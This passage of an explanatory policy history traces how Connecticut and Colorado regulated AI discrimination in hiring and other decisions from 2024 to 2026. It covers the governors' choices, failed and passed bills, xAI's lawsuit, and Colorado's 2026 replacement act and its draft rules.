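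This objection was only partly right. The act did not require intent, but its standard of reasonable care meant that a bad result alone was not a violation. Liability without intent was also less new to American discrimination law than Polis suggested. He had a better argument when he asked about the impact of a separate anti-discrimination framework only for AI. The act would have required an employer to write an impact assessment if it used software to reject older applicants, but not if it rejected them by hand.

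Polis's broadest complaint was that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation and discourage competition. He wrote that protecting consumers from AI discrimination was "better considered and applied by the federal government". Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* quotes him as wanting federal law to "limit and preempt" the states' varying requirements. If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to amend the law in line with evidence-based recommendations. He told legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*.

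Supporters had reservations too. Scherer, who had argued against the "controlling factor" test, criticized the act's enforcement provisions and its exemptions for small businesses and trade secrets. But he told The Colorado Sun that the act was as good as he could hope for, given its origins in "model legislation written by an HR tech company". He meant Workday. The company congratulated Polis and said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut but not in Colorado. Both accounts can be true, because Rodriguez's text came largely from Maroney's Connecticut bill.

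### Why the outcomes differed

IAPP attributed the failure in Connecticut to a reluctance to be the first state, and Lamont's statements support that. But that reluctance does not explain why Colorado acted differently. Polis signed Colorado's bill even though, with SB 2 dead, the state would be both first and alone, as its business groups repeatedly said.

Colorado's long lead time helps explain Polis's decision to sign, since he mentioned it both beforehand and in his letter. The task force also made his call for revision more credible. But the bill that Connecticut's Senate passed would also have given companies more than a year to prepare and a temporary right to fix violations, and it would have set up an AI advisory council. Lamont could have signed it and asked for amendments, as Polis did.

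Lamont objected mainly to the rules for business that the two bills shared. He liked several parts of Connecticut's bill that Colorado's lacked, such as those on deepfakes, so the extra material did not cause the bill to fail. Colorado's narrower scope may still have made its bill easier to pass.

Ritter stopped the bill through his control of the House calendar. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) attributed the failure to a standoff between him and Lamont. Ritter also told Newsday (2024) that some bills run out of time, though he was speaking about the session's failed bills in general. But Colorado's House passed its bill five days after taking it up on May 3, so a determined chamber could move quickly. Ritter had said that an explicit veto threat would stop him, and Lamont made one.

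The difference in outcome therefore seems to be due mostly to the two governors. Both were Democrats with business backgrounds, and they had similar worries about startups and a patchwork of state laws. Lamont saw those worries as reasons to stop Connecticut's bill, while Polis signed Colorado's and wanted the problems fixed before 2026. Rodriguez's persistence also mattered, because he got the bill to Polis even though the governor's own technology office had asked for a task force instead. It is harder to say why the governors chose differently, since their public statements show how each justified his decision but not what might have changed it.

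### Connecticut's later attempts

Maroney tried again in 2025 with SB 2. By then Colorado had its law, so Connecticut could no longer be first. The bill originally included duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination and write annual impact assessments. On May 14, after a day of negotiation with Republicans, Maroney dropped the discrimination provisions, weakened other requirements and exempted health care.

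The Senate passed the revised bill by 32 votes to 4, with all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans in favor, as CT Mirror (2025) reported. The remaining provisions were mostly about transparency and would have required companies to tell consumers when they used AI, what data it drew on and what decisions it made. Senator Gary Winfield, a Democrat who had defended the anti-discrimination rules in 2024, voted yes but said the bill now had a "glaring hole".

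The compromise won over Republicans, but Lamont still worried about a "patchwork quilt of regulations" in which Connecticut's would probably be stricter and broader than most. He also thought the state's consumer protection laws were already strong. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, said that a state with 1% of the country's population should not be among the first few to regulate AI. Ritter told Craven that he would "love to run the bill" if Maroney reached a deal with the administration (*CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*, 2025). They did not reach one, Lamont threatened a veto, and the House did not vote before the session ended on June 4.

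This second failure suggests that going first was never Lamont's main concern. He opposed a much weaker bill a year after Colorado had acted, when the argument was about going early rather than first.

Some of Maroney's ideas passed separately in 2025. The budget bill funded an online AI academy and made it a crime to share fake intimate images without consent. A privacy law, SB 1295, let people opt out of having automated systems use their personal data for important decisions about things like jobs, housing and insurance. It also let them question those decisions, according to CT Mirror.

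In 2026 Maroney and Lamont finally agreed on a bill, SB 5. It included material from two of Lamont's bills, including rules on children's use of social media and chatbots and a regulatory sandbox for testing new products. Lamont therefore could no longer veto Maroney's rules without losing his own proposals. The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 4 on April 21, and the House, voting on one of these bills for the first time, passed it by 131 to 17 on May 1. CT Mirror (2026) reported that several House Republicans supported it because it had addressed their worries about small businesses.

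Lamont signed the act on May 27, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), lawyers who summarized the act for businesses, give the date as May 29, but the legislature's record is the better authority.

SB 5 regulates particular uses of AI, including companion chatbots, AI subscriptions and the labeling of AI-generated media. It also protects employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Only its employment rules closely resemble the core of the 2024 bill. They still distinguish developers from deployers and require developers to give deployers the information they need to comply. They also still use the phrase "substantial factor" to define which hiring and workplace tools the law covers, as the legal summary *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026)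 shows.

The act drops the heavier duties. Marmor and colleagues note that its employment rules require no risk assessments or internal governance programs, and that the act does not address "algorithmic discrimination". These rules do not apply to decisions about loans, housing and insurance, which SB 2 (2024) would have covered.

SB 5 would require the employer with the résumé-scoring program to tell applicants beforehand that it was using the program, why, and with what personal data. The employer would not have to write the impact assessment that might have revealed the problem with graduation dates. The 58-year-old engineer could still bring a complaint under the state's fair employment law, and under SB 5 the employer could not cite its use of the software as a defense. These employment rules apply to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027.

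## Colorado's law after signing: two years of delay, then replacement

On June 13, 2024, less than a month after Polis signed the Colorado act, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez, the act's sponsor, published a letter promising to revise it before it took effect. They wanted to limit it to the riskiest systems and regulate the developers of those systems instead of small companies that only used software they had bought. Companies would no longer have to make disclosures in advance, and the attorney general would investigate complaints after the fact. Consumers would exercise their right of appeal by complaining to his office. The three also said they were open to delaying the law so that it could match those of other states.

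The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, which Rodriguez chaired, then looked for a compromise. In early 2025 its members agreed on minor points but remained deadlocked over the duty of reasonable care and the definition of "substantial factor". The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that business and consumer representatives had found little common ground.

### Two failed attempts in May 2025

Rodriguez and Representative Brianna Titone, the House sponsor of the 2024 act, introduced SB 25-318 about a week before the 2025 session's final days. The bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care and requirements on impact assessments and reporting, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). It would have delayed the most demanding provisions until 2027 and given some small businesses until 2029. It would also have raised the small-business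 threshold from 50 workers to 100.

Business groups still opposed it. At a Senate committee hearing on May 5, Brittany Morris Saunders of the Colorado Technology Association asked for a delay to the end of 2026, while Rodriguez was offering to move the law's start only from February 1 to April 14. Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association thought late changes to the bill would make it cover every approved or declined card payment, because banks use software to detect fraud. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the state AFL-CIO, replied that the industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and that its members could not agree on the rest.

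Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. She answered that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill. He then asked the committee to kill the bill, and it voted 5 to 2 to do so.

Later that day Polis, Weiser, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and three other leading Democrats urged the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. It was too late to pass a new bill, so the next evening Representative William Lindstedt tried to add the delay to SB 25-322, a technical bill about the attorney general's office. The House had to pass it by midnight. The majority leader limited debate to an hour, but the House refused her call for a quick vote. Titone talked until midnight, so SB 25-322 also died (Government Technology, *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules*, 2025).

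Titone had sponsored SB 25-318, so she was evidently willing to accept some delay. Lindstedt's amendment would have given companies eleven more months without settling anything about the law itself.

### The August 2025 special session

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, and added the AI law to the agenda. Simon (2025), in *Colorado's AI Act*, describes four competing bills. Rodriguez's SB 25B-004 would have replaced the 2024 act with a shorter law based on disclosure. SB 25B-008 would have repealed the act and relied on discrimination rules that apply to any technology. HB 25B-1009 would have narrowed it to employment and public safety, while HB 25B-1008 would have kept only minimal disclosures. Simon, citing Axios Denver, writes that more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Rodriguez's bill.

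By Sunday, August 24, leading Democrats believed they had the outline of a deal. Rodriguez had dropped a requirement that deployers tell rejected people which 20 personal characteristics had most influenced the decision. But late that night he introduced an amendment making developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination. He also removed safe harbors that would have protected them in some circumstances.

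Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect all the damages from any one of the parties responsible. Suppose a court awarded $100,000 to the 58-year-old engineer whom the résumé-scoring program rejected. She could demand the full sum from the vendor even if the employer was mostly to blame, and it would then be up to the vendor to recover the employer's share.

The deal had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez told the Senate that consumer groups, educators, labor and business had agreed on a compromise, but that the technology industry had decided "overnight" that it preferred to return to the 2024 act. Titone said the companies "don't want to be responsible". The Colorado Chamber of Commerce argued that the liability provision would raise legal risks for all businesses and discourage AI development. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, said the proposed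 deal "fell short", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

Both sides therefore agreed that liability had blocked the deal. But Rodriguez exaggerated the support for his compromise, since the state's main business group had urged legislators to reject the provision. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* (2025) reported that groups representing school boards and school executives also welcomed a delay because they said they could not afford to comply by February. The industry reasonably objected to paying for a customer's misuse of its software. But according to Simon, Rodriguez offered to withdraw the amendment and still could not save the deal, which suggests that the two sides had also stopped trusting each other.

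Rodriguez replaced his 13-page bill with one that delayed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off it. The House passed the bill 48–14, with Democrats casting 12 of the 14 opposing votes, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The Colorado Sun gives the Senate vote as 29–3, while The Sum & Substance gives it as 32–2.

Simon, who supported the law, concluded that it had proved remarkably durable and that wholesale changes before the new deadline were "practically impossible". He was right that its opponents had won only a short delay, but the legislature replaced the law within nine months.

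### Federal pressure and the xAI lawsuit

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order establishing an AI Litigation Task Force as part of a broader federal effort against state AI laws. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state laws that placed "undue burdens" on AI. Polis was sympathetic to the general idea. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that he had supported a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weiser had opposed.

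Also in March, a group led by Polis's office published a draft replacement for the 2024 act. The group included legislators and representatives of industry, consumers and school districts. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the draft dropped the requirements for reasonable care, risk management programs and impact assessments, and moved the starting date to January 1, 2027. Developers would be liable for discrimination when a customer used their technology as designed. Deployers would be liable if they had modified the technology or used it in a way the developer did not intend.

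No legislator had formally introduced the draft when Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9. xAI said its chatbot, Grok, counted as a high-risk system because businesses could use it for tasks such as screening résumés. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) focused on the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the act would force it to distinguish discrimination Colorado liked from discrimination Colorado disliked and to change Grok's answers accordingly. It said this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

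xAI also argued that important terms in the law were unconstitutionally vague and that Colorado was regulating business outside its borders. The company had customers in the state but no office there.

The free speech claim seems weak, because the exception permitted efforts to increase diversity but did not require them. The equal protection claim had a clearer basis in the text, which was more lenient toward some unequal treatment because of its purpose. But a company relying on the exception would still have had to obey existing civil rights law.

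Two weeks later the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. According to the National Law Review, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law under the December order. Weiser was in an awkward position as the defendant because xAI could quote his August 2025 remark that the law was "really problematic". He joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines while legislators worked on a new bill.

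Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. His order protected companies from investigation or penalties for any violation that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), xAI would have to file a new motion, and amend its complaint if necessary, within 28 days after Colorado adopted final rules or a replacement law. Chung did not rule on whether the act was constitutional.

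### The 2026 Colorado act

The legislature was considering SB 26-189 by May 1 and passed it on May 12. Polis signed it two days later. Rodriguez sponsored the bill, and its supporters included Titone and the Senate's Republican leader, Cleave Simpson. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," Rodriguez said of the 2024 act, in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

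The lawsuit and the June 30 deadline probably helped the bill pass quickly, but they did not determine its main features. The governor's group had published its draft before xAI sued, and Rodriguez had proposed dropping reasonable care a year earlier. The December executive order came before the draft, so its influence is harder to judge.

The new act covers *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT), which it defines as technology that uses personal data to generate outputs, such as scores or recommendations, for decisions about individuals. Its main duties apply when an output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The table compares the two acts, using the signed text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) for the new one.

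| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk program and impact assessments | Deployers, with an exemption for some small firms | Removed |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Information from developer to deployer | Uses, limits, training data and bias testing | Uses, limits, categories of training data and instructions for human review |
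| Notice before a decision | Deployer tells the person about the system and its purpose | A prominent public notice or nearby link is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution and the data used | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the system's role; more detail on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
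| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Time to fix violations | No set period | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |
| Private lawsuits under the act | No | No |

Under the 2026 act, the employer with the résumé-scoring program could post a notice on its careers page. After rejecting the engineer, it would have 30 days to describe the decision and the program's role in it. She could then ask for the program's name, its developer and the sources of her data. Her graduation date is accurate, so the right to correct data would not help her. Human review might help, because the reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not default to the program's score.

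But the act would not require the employer to check whether the program was rejecting older applicants in general. A reviewer could reverse her rejection without noticing the pattern. Dropping that requirement is the most important change from the 2024 act.

The engineer could still sue under existing discrimination law. For such suits, the new act settles the liability dispute of August 2025 largely in the industry's favor. A court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. If it found the vendor 70% responsible for her $100,000 loss, the vendor's share would be $70,000 and the employer's $30,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, though it leaves in place any that existing law allows. Developers conceded that contracts generally cannot make the customer pay for discrimination caused by the developer's own conduct, and that a developer can be liable when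 customers use its product as intended.

The act is also narrower. It drops legal services from the list of covered decisions and expressly excludes advertising, so it would not cover Ball's example of a job advertisement that an algorithm shows mainly to young people. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most health care providers in the state are exempt from the main duties, except when they use the technology for employment decisions. EPIC objected that many of the organizations most likely to use these systems would not have to meet the requirements.

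The new act differs from what Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez proposed in their June 2024 letter. They wanted to move away from advance disclosure and shift the burden from deployers to developers. The act consists largely of disclosure duties, most of which fall on deployers, and it has no exemption for small firms. It did relieve businesses of the duty of reasonable care, which the letter had not mentioned.

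Violations remain deceptive trade practices, which only the attorney general can pursue under the act. He must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks it can be fixed, unless the company broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little money, his office will probably depend heavily on complaints from people who have read the notices.

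### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The act required Weiser to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027, the day its main duties begin. He published a first draft on August 11, 2026. It offered two tests for "materially influence", and the choice between them would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips (2026), an employment law firm. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) planned to release a revised draft by September 23 but did not do so until October 6, less than three weeks before the public hearing.

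In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice of test but objected to much of the detail. Under the October draft, the state would presume that an output had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. A recruiter who read a low score and rejected the applicant for unrelated reasons would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw argued that this confused correlation with causation.

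He had a point, but the employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. The employer is also the party most likely to have that evidence, and the act expressly allows Weiser to write presumptions into the rules.

Crenshaw was less convincing on human review. He wrote that the act required only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but the act also requires the reviewer to consider the available primary evidence and have enough information to understand the system's output. He also objected to a rule requiring deployers to name their sources of personal data, including data brokers and former employers. He wanted them to name only categories of sources, but the act lists "categories" and "sources" separately, which favors Weiser's reading.

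At the October 26 hearing, technology, banking and other business groups asked for more time to comply, Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. Crenshaw wanted companies to have at least 12 months after publication of the final rules. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind future enforcement decisions. The complaint about timing was fair, since companies might see the final rules only days before they had to follow them. But the legislature set the January 1 date, and Weiser probably could not postpone the act's own duties by rule. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked him for stronger rules instead.

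By early December there were no reports of final rules or a ruling in xAI's case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned in May that the lawsuit could still delay the new act. EPIC thought that some or all of xAI's claims might now be moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. The new act drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination at the center of the complaint, along with its exception for diversity. xAI could still argue that the remaining disclosure duties compel speech, but it would need a substantially different case.

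In July 2026, two months after Colorado repealed its old law, a Trump administration proposal on state AI laws still singled out that law's ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira (2026) in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the replacement law to take effect on January 1, the same day as California's rules on automated decisions.
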